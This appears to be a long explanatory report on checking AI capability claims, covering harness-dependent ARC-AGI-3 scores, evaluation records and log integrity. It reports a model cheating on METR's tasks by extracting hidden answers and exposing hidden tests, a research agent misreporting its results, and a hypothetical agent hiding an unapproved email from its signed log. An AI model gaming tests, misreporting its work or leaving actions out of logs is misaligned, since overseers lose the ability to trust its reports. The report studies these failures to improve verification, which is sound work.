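| Decision rule | Supported if the best of the six runs reaches 95%; contradicted if there are scores for all six and none reaches 95%; otherwise undecidable |
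| Result | (a) Contradicted: best score 62.7%. (b) Supported: best score 99.9% |
| Not covered | Other tasks, other models, general intelligence |

The verdict depends entirely on the harness. Anyone who fills in this worksheet now will choose the threshold already knowing the scores, but any threshold from 63% to 99% gives the same two verdicts.

Taking the best of six runs makes little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged about 98.3%. In the Standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a claim about that harness should specify the reasoning level. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the variation between identical runs is unknown.

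OpenAI's sentence did not name a harness, but in a footnote the company said it had used its own, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote makes the claim version (b), which the evidence supports.

The comparison with other models is less sound. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still a large improvement. "Astra is much better than Sol at ARC-AGI-3" is a separate claim, and its worksheet would have to specify the same harness for both models.

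OpenAI had made the case for its settings five weeks before the release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The foundation's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest ones once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to condense long conversations, and both features are switched on in its products. When OpenAI turned them on for the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. On this view, the foundation had tested Sol under a handicap that no customer would face.

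ARC Prize answers that a minimal, shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it excluded special harnesses partly because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder reports a test in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

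That result is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker one against OpenAI's general settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, made a similar distinction in July. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The foundation now publishes both results with labels.

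Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, whereas The Next Web says that any developer can use the same features. These descriptions probably refer to different kinds of access. OpenAI's customers can switch the features on for OpenAI's models, but a competitor can't use them to run its own model.

Which harness is better depends on who is asking. A company that plans to build a product on Astra would use something like the Provider Adapter, so the 99.9% is more relevant to it. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with competing models, although a shared interface may still suit one company's model more than another's.

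The worksheet should also include the date of the claim, because announcements change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared versions of OpenAI's page and found that several figures had changed. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the release gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. In the foundation's table, 98.6% is the score at the highest reasoning level and 99.9% is the score two levels lower, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best result. OpenAI told Forlini that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

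The published rate of false statements for Astra on an internal test changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even give the number of questions in that test. An outsider could not specify the task behind either figure.

#### From the score to human level and general intelligence

"Human level" needs a definition too. Months before Astra's release, the foundation defined beating the benchmark as matching or exceeding human efficiency on games the system was seeing for the first time, averaged across all the private games. In the Provider Adapter harness at the highest reasoning level, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity. But the published scores are for the semi-private games, and the foundation keeps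 another set for its competition. If "all the private games" includes that set, readers can't tell from the published scores whether Astra has beaten the benchmark as originally defined.

The baseline also leaves out people who didn't finish a level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. So even Astra's 62.7% might be better than an average person's score, but the two figures come from different games, and the foundation says the public ones are harder.

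At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. This is a claim about a construct, AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. It pointed out that the foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

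One way to test a broad claim is to work out what else should be true if it is correct, then check. If Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 reflected a large improvement in general ability, Astra should also have improved on many other tests. OpenAI's table shows some large gains in science and cybersecurity. But it also lists Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent testing company. The index might miss an important improvement, but the small difference counts against explaining the ARC-AGI-3 gain simply as general progress.

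In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%, and the foundation that runs the benchmark credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also describes its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used, and outsiders have little way to check Witness because it is private. Even if the 30.2% is accurate, "stronger logical reasoning" could be too broad an explanation of it.

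### Choosing the decision rule before seeing the results

A checker who chooses the decision rule after seeing the results can sometimes choose the verdict as well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an example in June 2026. It had tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

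Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to expose the hidden tests.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

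Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems right, because the model has not done the task. But the model might have succeeded if it had worked honestly, so the resulting low figure may understate its ability. Leaving these attempts out avoids assuming either success or failure, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes is hard to defend as a measure of programming skill, though someone who wants to know whether the model can get past a test's defences might care about those attempts.

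Suppose someone claims that Sol's time horizon is at least 24 hours. By the central estimates, the claim is false if cheating counts as failure and true under either of the other methods. People who wanted to promote or belittle the model could therefore find a defensible reason for the answer they preferred without altering any records.

If the decision rule requires the whole confidence interval to fall on one side of 24 hours, the claim can't be settled, whether METR counts cheating as failure or leaves it out. A good rule therefore has to account for uncertainty as well as cheating.

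METR had an established rule, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour figure for convenience. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

An existing rule can work badly when a model does something unexpected, or does something much more often than expected. The checker should then change the rule openly, explain why, and give the result under both the old rule and the new one. METR did most of this by publishing all three estimates and identifying the one that followed its standard method.

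## The records an evaluation has to leave

METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it knew which attempts involved cheating. An outsider with only the 11.3-hour figure could not have worked out the other two. A checker can apply a decision rule, or see what a different rule would give, only if the evaluators kept and published the records needed to do so.

### What each record lets an outsider test

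The table lists the main records behind a benchmark result, such as the claim that model M solves 60% of 200 programming tasks. Sampling settings control how random the model's choice of words is. The budget is the amount of time, money or text the model may use on each task.

| Record | What an outsider can test with it |
|---|---|
| Task items and their version | Whether the tasks fit the claim, whether any are faulty, and whether two scores come from the same test |
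| Exact model identifier | Whether a later test uses the same model or an updated one with the same name |
| Prompts | Whether the wording gave hints or left out something the model needed |
| Harness code | Whether crashes, lost context or automatic retries affected the score |
| Tools | Whether the model could look up the answers, or lacked a tool that the claim assumes |
| Sampling settings | Whether a rerun uses the same degree of randomness |
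| Budget | Whether the model failed or ran out of time, and what a success cost |
| Number of attempts | Whether the figure is a first-try rate or the best of several tries |
| Transcripts | Whether the model solved the task, cheated or met a fault in the test |
| Grader code | Whether the grader passes wrong answers or rejects right ones |
| Score for each item | Whether the total is correct, and which kinds of task the model fails |
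| Exclusions | How the result changes if the dropped tasks count as failures |
| Human baseline data | Whether the people were suitable and had the same time and tools as the model |

A checker rarely needs all of these records. To recalculate M's 60%, they need only the item scores, the exclusions and the number of attempts. To run the test again, they need the tasks, model, prompts, harness, tools, settings, budget and grader. If the claim is that M once solved a particular hard problem, the transcript of that attempt matters most. A human baseline matters only if someone compares M with people.

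A system may fail a task only because its budget ran out. Suppose the harness limited M to 50 steps per task, and 30 of its 80 failures reached that limit. With more steps, M might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 30 tasks, so its score could have been between 60% and 75%.

Researchers outside the companies leave gaps in their records too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the AI models they test, includes a checklist called VERSIO-AI for reporting a model's configuration. The audit identifies six papers that meet the checklist, each within a limited scope. It suggests that journals could require the checklist's three core items at submission.

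### STREAM, EvalCards and the NIST draft

When developers release a new model, they usually describe their tests in a model report, also called a system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, in six categories, for what such a report should include. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria are for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that could help someone make a weapon, but McCaslin and colleagues expect many of them to suit other subjects.

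The first category, threat relevance, has three criteria. The report must explain which ability the test measures and which danger it relates to, give a sample question with an answer, and state what scores would be strong evidence that the model has the ability or lacks it. In one invented example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. For full credit, the report must say whether the evaluators chose the threshold before running the test.

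Nine criteria concern how the evaluators built and graded the test. The report must give the number of questions and, if the evaluators used only part of a longer test, explain how they picked that part. It must describe the question format, the scoring, and how the evaluators wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, readers need to know who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model graded them, readers need to know which model, how it worked, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders. The report must also describe any changes to a published test. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in the ProtocolQA benchmark to open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A reader who did not know this might compare o3's score with earlier scores on the easier version.

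Three criteria cover elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The report must identify the exact model version, the safety measures that were active, and the techniques the evaluators used. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses will score badly on them even if it could answer them correctly, so readers need to know whether the evaluators had turned the refusals off.

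Three more criteria cover the model's performance. The report must give representative statistics such as the mean, state the uncertainty and the number of runs, and include results under other test conditions.

The five criteria on baselines depend on whether people took the test. If they did, the report must describe who they were, how the evaluators recruited them and got them to do their best, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. If no one did, the report must explain why a human baseline was unsuitable and offer another comparison.

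The last category covers interpretation and has five criteria. The report must connect its conclusions to the evidence and state what findings would overturn those conclusions. It must also predict how well models will perform in the near future, say how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about the results. The time available matters because companies often test models under commercial pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

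An assessor gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Information must be in the model report itself to count, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains it. McCaslin and colleagues looked for ambiguous wording in a late draft of the standard by having five people use it to score two real model reports.

A high score shows that a report is informative, but the test it describes may still be badly flawed, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. The checklist also doesn't include the harness code, the full transcripts or the score for each question, so a developer could satisfy every criterion that applies to its test and still leave outsiders unable to recalculate the result.

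Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a shorter record that a developer could place beside the model wherever people download it. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and sorted the problems into three groups: results that others can't reproduce, results that are hard to find or understand, and results that nobody can effectively challenge. Their card lists the languages and the kinds of input and output that the evaluators tested, then gives each benchmark a row with the metric, the score and the prompting method.

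This layout makes omissions easy to see. A sample card for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, lists scores on eleven benchmarks but doesn't name the metric for six of them, and its safety section is empty. The sample cards have no field for the number of runs, the margin of error, the harness or a human baseline, though a developer could add these in footnotes.

EvalCards also include a procedure for disputing a result, which STREAM's checklist lacks. Developers would link to a form for reporting errors, name the team that answers the reports, and publish that team's deadlines and criteria. If the team confirmed an error, it would correct the card or run more tests.

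In July 2026, NIST published a broader draft, AI 300-1, titled *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It provides templates for describing datasets and models, and advises organisations on how to produce the documents. Much of the advice is about keeping documents usable after publication. They should be easy to find, show when they were last updated, and come in versions that both people and software can read. The draft also advises staff to write the documentation as they work instead of reconstructing it at the end. Compliance would be voluntary. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and plans another revision, which may be the final one.

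The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, the numbers set during training. It leaves out the rest of the system, including filters that check the model's output, because NIST considers documenting whole systems a less mature practice. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a capability claim, because a description of the model alone would not explain, for example, why GPT-6 Astra scored so differently in ARC Prize's two harnesses. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had objected to the exclusion in an earlier version. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. It pointed to several existing frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to commit to covering systems later.

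### A working log format

Evaluators don't have to assemble most of these records by hand. Inspect, a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log every time someone runs a test with it. Inspect calls each question or task in the test a sample. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes twelve main fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `version` | The version of the log format |
| `status` | Whether the run has only started, succeeded or ended in an error |
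| `error` | The details of any error that ended the run |
| `eval` | The name of the test, the model and the time of creation |
| `plan` | The steps the harness took the model through, and the model's settings |
| `samples` | Each item's input, the model's output, the expected answer and the score |
| `reductions` | Combined scores for items that the model attempted several times |
| `results` | The overall scores |
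| `stats` | How much text the model read and wrote |
| `tags` | Labels for the run |
| `metadata` | Other notes about the run |
| `log_updates` | Later changes to the labels and notes, with who made them |

A checker with the log for M's test would look at `status` first, because an interrupted run may contain only the tasks M finished early. The checker could then recalculate `results` from `samples` and read the transcripts of any tasks whose scores looked odd.

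The log also records changes people make during or after a run. If evaluators find a fault in the grader and correct a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score and adds the new one, its author and the reason. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes similar records for samples evaluators declare invalid and for settings they change during a run. If someone doubled the time limit halfway through M's test, for example, the log would show the old limit, the new one, and who changed it.

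By default, Inspect saves the raw messages between the harness and the model's provider for only the first few calls and any that fail, but evaluators can choose to save them all. For several large providers, it also saves an identification number for nearly every request, which an evaluator can use to ask the provider about a particular call.

When a run crashes, Inspect can retry it, reusing the finished samples and writing a second log. The first log stays where it was, so a developer who publishes only the second hasn't shown the whole history. This doesn't matter much if the network failed, but if M's own code crashed the harness, the retry gave M another attempt at the tasks that had gone badly.

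An Inspect log is still an ordinary file, so anyone with write access can change it without using the editing function. The log's edit history guards well against honest confusion, but detecting deliberate changes takes other methods, such as digital signatures and hashes. Resuming a run also executes the code named in the log, so UK AISI advises people to resume runs only from logs they trust.

### Claims of discovery

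A claim that a model has discovered something needs further records. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that recent reports of machine discovery omit most of these records.

The first missing record is the transcript. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the model and how much came from the scientists' prompts. One conversation may not be enough, because many products carry a summary of earlier chats into later ones. A researcher might explain the key idea on Monday and get it back on Thursday as the model's suggestion, so Mossel asks for the context of every chat that contributed.

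Readers also need a way to rule out that the result was already in the training data. Developers train models on huge collections of text, much of it private, and the public has no tool for searching them. Even a search could miss the result, because it might appear in another language or in different terms.

Scientists who use an AI model in their research seldom report failed attempts or show what they could have achieved with the same time and money but without the model. A claim that AI made a project faster depends on that comparison. Developers also keep updating their models, which can prevent even the original team from repeating the work.

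Mossel would require the training method, the training data (with a tool to search it), the model and the full transcript to be public. If the claim is that AI made scientists more efficient, the report should also list who worked on the project, how much effort they put in and what resources they used.

A closed commercial model could not meet these requirements, but some claims about such a model don't need all of them. If a company says its model produced a correct proof, mathematicians can check the proof without knowing where it came from. To support the claim that nobody gave the model the main idea, the company needs to publish the transcripts and any earlier context. The training data is essential if the company says the model worked out the proof instead of recalling it.

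Mossel goes further and says that claims without this disclosure fail Karl Popper's test for scientific statements, which is that evidence must be able to prove them wrong. That seems too strong, because the developer might be able to refute a claim like "The proof was not in the training data" by searching the data. For outsiders the claim is undecidable, in Zhao's sense, because they can't get the record. Zhao's view gives them no more reason to accept the claim than Mossel's does, but it allows that releasing the record could settle it.

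If a developer published its dataset, outsiders would still need to check that it trained the model on that data and nothing else. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that such disclosures are still technically difficult to check, and that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate complaints about them. It recommends that governments not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also build the means to verify them. In the meantime, an outsider can search the published literature for the result. Finding it there is strong evidence that it isn't new, as the Erdős episode showed, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that it is, since the training data may include unpublished work.

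### From sentences to records

Even complete records are of little use if readers can't tell which record supports which sentence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a paper on how AI agents answer questions, comes with a claim ledger, a separate file that links every sentence or table cell containing a number to a particular line in a file that no longer changes.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose two measures of how well such links work. They have in mind AI agents that search the literature and write research reports, but the measures suit a report by anyone:

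- provenance coverage = the number of claims that a reader can trace all the way to a source, divided by the total number of claims
- provenance soundness = the number of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim, divided by the total number of pairs

Suppose a developer's report on model M makes 40 factual claims. A checker can trace 30 of them to a source, one source for each, so coverage is 30/40, or 75%. After reading the 30 sources, the checker finds that 24 support their claims, so soundness is 24/30, or 80%. Multiplying the two gives 60%, the share of all claims that have support (24 of 40). If the developer announced only that 80% of its citations were sound, readers would not learn about the ten claims without a source.

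The multiplication works only when each claim has one source. If each of the 30 claims had two sources, there would be 60 claim-source pairs, and at 80% soundness 12 of them would fail. If those failures fell on 12 different claims, each claim would still have one good source, so 30 of the 40 claims (75%) would have support. If they fell on both sources of six claims, only 24 (60%) would. It is therefore better to count the supported claims directly.

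The 16 unsupported claims may still be true. Ten have no traceable source, so the checker can't tell from the report whether they are true. For the other six, the checker should say whether the source contradicts the claim or is about something else. The totals also give every claim equal weight. The 24 supported claims might include M's release date and the number of tasks but not the 60% that the developer put in its headline.

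Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement. Rasheed and colleagues propose using software to score how strongly the source implies the claim, and accepting the source as support if the score is above a threshold that depends on the field. This software is another grader that can make mistakes.

Their main example of why the extra effort is worthwhile comes from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early research agent from Sakana. The agent had to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The agent nevertheless claimed in its paper that training had become more efficient. The logs showed what code had run and what it produced, but experts needed hours to trace how the results had led to that claim.

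Rasheed and colleagues add two measures to catch such problems. One is what share of the conflicts between sources the report acknowledges, since a report could have perfect coverage and soundness while citing only the favourable results. The other is the average time an expert needs to check a claim. They have not yet shown how existing systems compare on all four measures.

Automated checks often test something easier than whether the evidence supports each claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes an audit that compared the function names, settings and figures in an AI-written report with the underlying files, and confirmed that the cited papers existed. The audit found no substantive mismatch, but the paper says that this doesn't replace an audit of each claim. Similarly, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) used software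 to check 26 references and found no errors, but cautions that the check doesn't show whether each source supports the sentence that cites it.

A correct calculation can fail to support the claim that cites it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim in a paper, the artefact that someone runs to test it, and the verdict that the software returns. If a developer claims that M improved on all 200 tasks but the script compares only 150 of them, the script may correctly report an improvement. Rerunning the script will not reveal that it tests only part of the claim.

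### How much developers disclose

Two surveys from 2026 tried to measure how often published claims come with enough evidence to check them. In one of them, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. He asked whether an outsider could validate each claim using only what the developer had released with it, and scored the claims on six points. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the material the evaluators used.

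In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule studied 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project at Stanford University. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

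The two headline figures are not comparable. A claim can have good supporting evidence even if an outsider can't verify it directly, and the surveys covered different kinds of documents. Neither survey measured how many claims were true.

Chaudhury's survey is small, and he presents it as a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share. That is almost exactly the range to expect if all 412 claims were independent, but claims from the same model card probably share its strengths and weaknesses, so the real uncertainty is likely larger. The range also doesn't account for disagreement about how to rate a claim. Still, both surveys suggest that inadequate evidence is common, and clearer test descriptions from developers could partly fix the problems Chaudhury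 found most often.

### What disclosure costs

Publishing everything in the table of records would sometimes do harm. If a developer releases the test questions, other developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later models will score higher without being more capable. Publishing full transcripts has the same effect, because they contain the questions. ARC Prize withholds some of its games from developers for this reason. An evaluator can still publish a score for each numbered question without its text, and release the questions once the test is no longer used.

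A sample question gives readers some idea of a secret test. STREAM asks evaluators to say how typical the sample is, and one of its example answers places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Without that information, a developer could show its hardest question and let readers assume the rest were as hard.

Some questions and answers are dangerous to publish. In the same example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the name of a virus, the genetic changes and about 600 words of laboratory steps. Readers can still see what kind of task it was and how much detail the model gave, but they can't judge whether the answer was right. A developer that withholds such details can still earn full credit under STREAM if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

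Raw logs can also expose people and organisations. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* keeps its raw evidence private because the provider's messages contained details of the researchers' organisation, network and individual requests. The researchers plan to release an edited version, and the current version of the paper does not claim public reproducibility. Removing such details also makes the evidence harder to check, because a request number lets a provider confirm that a call took place.

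Gathering information for a document can cause harm before anything is published. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that staff may copy sensitive data to a less secure place or become able to identify people in a dataset. They also list slower releases, lost trade secrets and help for attackers among the risks. In their draft, they tell organisations to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, which is reasonable but lets a company decide for itself what is proprietary.

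These drawbacks apply mainly to publishing the questions, transcripts, and sometimes the prompts and harness. They are much smaller for the number of attempts, exclusions, dates, model version and margin of error. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. A developer may have a good reason to keep its biology questions secret, but that reason doesn't justify withholding how many times it ran the test.

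## Who wrote the records, and whether they are complete

Suppose the developer of model M publishes 200 transcripts, a score for each task and all the code. The developer's own harness wrote those records, so an outsider still needs to know whether they have integrity, meaning that no one has altered their entries, and whether they are complete, meaning that they contain every event they should. Cryptography can protect integrity well but does little for completeness. Zhao notes that companies often offer signed logs as audit trails, but such logs can still omit events.

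### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to a file they can't guess. If M's developer publishes the hash of its score file in March and the file itself in June, anyone can hash the June file and compare. A match shows that the file is the one from March, but not who wrote it or whether the scores are right.

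A digital signature connects a file to a person or organisation. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software uses the secret key and the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature on M's log shows that someone with the developer's secret key signed exactly that log. This protects readers against forgeries by other people, but the developer can still change the log and sign it again.

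A hash chain links the entries of a log. With each new entry, the harness stores a hash calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If someone later changes M's failure on task 40 into a success, the hash for entry 40 no longer matches, and correcting it makes the hash for entry 41 wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who controls the log can quickly recalculate all these hashes, so an outsider who has only the log would not notice the change, but one who received the final hash when the run ended would. Whoever controls the log could also delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter but valid chain.

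An outside checkpoint prevents this. The developer regularly sends the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a public timestamping service, which records when the hash arrived. If the developer then changes or removes an earlier entry, the log no longer matches the checkpoint. The developer can still change entries that no checkpoint covers yet, so a single checkpoint a week after the run would be of little use. And if the harness recorded a failure as a success, the checkpoint only proves that the false entry existed by the time the hash arrived.

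### Committing to a finding before revealing it

Sometimes a developer wants to show that it has a result before the result is safe to publish. For example, its model may have found a flaw in widely used software, and a description of the flaw would help attackers until someone repairs it. The developer can make a hash commitment, which means publishing a hash of the description now and the description itself after the repair.

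A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. Suppose the developer commits to M's score by publishing the hash of a whole percentage. Anyone could hash all 101 possibilities, from "0%" to "100%", and see which one matches. The developer should therefore add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and keep both secret. When it later publishes both, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the developer hasn't substituted a different text.

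Scientists used a cruder method long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force". An anagram is a weak commitment because its author may be able to rearrange the same letters into a different answer.

Researchers can also commit to a method before they test it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether outsiders can check the logs that agent harnesses write. Part of the study tested a set of rules for detecting false logs. To show that they hadn't adjusted the rules to suit the logs, the researchers registered the rules, with their hashes, before the first run of that test and released them with the results.

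A commitment proves that the developer had the text by the date the hash appeared. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, or that a model found it rather than an employee. It also doesn't show how many other commitments the developer made. With 32 hashes, someone could commit to every possible outcome of five coin tosses and later reveal only the correct one. An outsider should ask for a list of all the developer's commitments and treat any that the developer never reveals as possible failures.

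### A genuine log with missing entries

In Zhao's example, a firm says a person approves its AI agent's emails. The agent's log for March lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, and the log's signature and hash chain both pass their checks. But the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four such emails from the agent's account.

The signature and the chain are valid because they cover only the three entries in the log. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The gateway's record can't show which happened because it lists the account but not the program that sent the message. The firm's approval server has no approval for the fourth email, so the agent broke the policy if it sent that email. The claim doesn't cover emails sent by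 a person. Zhao therefore marks the verdict on the fourth email as undecidable and recommends that the gateway also record the sending program.

Without the gateway, an auditor wouldn't have known there was anything to investigate. Zhao proves a general version of this, the same-records lemma. Suppose there are two possible histories of March. In the first, the agent sent two emails, both approved by a person. In the second, it also sent a third, unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so a checker who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only verdict that can't be wrong is "undecidable".

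The lemma also implies a second result, about coverage. Suppose the agent could always have broken the policy once more without changing any record someone else keeps. Then a checker who never gives a wrong verdict can never find the claim supported. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not help, because an action the agent never logged does not alter any of them.

This is a strict standard. A buyer might reasonably believe a firm with a good history and nothing to gain from hiding an email. But the buyer would then be relying on the firm's testimony, and shouldn't treat it as independent evidence just because the log is signed.

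The proof also assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave out actions but never invent them. That assumption suits a claim that something never went wrong, because the obvious way to cheat is to hide a violation. It also suits a claimed success rate, which a developer could inflate by leaving out failures. If a developer claims that M solved a hard problem at least once, the greater danger is an invented success. A missing entry can still matter if the developer also says that M had no help, since it might be the message in which someone gave M the main idea.

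Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider and made the harness write a false log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, such as a closing report that the tests had passed. The chain verified on all 28 because nobody had changed the logs after the harness wrote them. A separate log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods.

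Log entries also go missing when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs for this reason or a similar one. Every surviving entry was accurate and the logs looked complete, but someone using them to count the model's badly formed tool calls would get too low a number.

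#### Careful reading is a poor substitute

To test whether an experienced reader would notice something wrong in a log, Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs, removing, changing or adding one entry in each. They used only alterations for which a strong AI model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, did no better than chance at picking out the altered one.

Three AI models then read the logs one at a time. The first flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. The second also flagged 49% of the altered logs, but wrongly flagged 20% of the originals. The third flagged 85% of the altered logs, but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Twenty people also read the logs, with three people reading each one. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

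Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful accounts of the runs. One model labelled 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also labelled 5 of 13 accurate logs that way. The other flagged accurate logs more often than incomplete ones.

The models still understood the transcripts well. They correctly named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, depending on the model. A correct summary of a transcript is therefore not evidence that the transcript is complete.

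### A second writer

As a remedy, Zhao recommends a second writer, as do Dai and colleagues. This is someone or something outside the claimant's control that records the same events, such as the mail gateway in Zhao's example. The auditor checks each record against the other. An email that appears only at the gateway may be missing from the agent's log, and one that appears only in the log may never have been sent.

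Dai and colleagues built a program that kept a second log of a coding agent's work, separate from the one the harness wrote. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started, and every file the agent changed. The harness couldn't write to this second log, and in the strictest test it could reach the model only through the recording program. Software then compared the two logs entry by entry.

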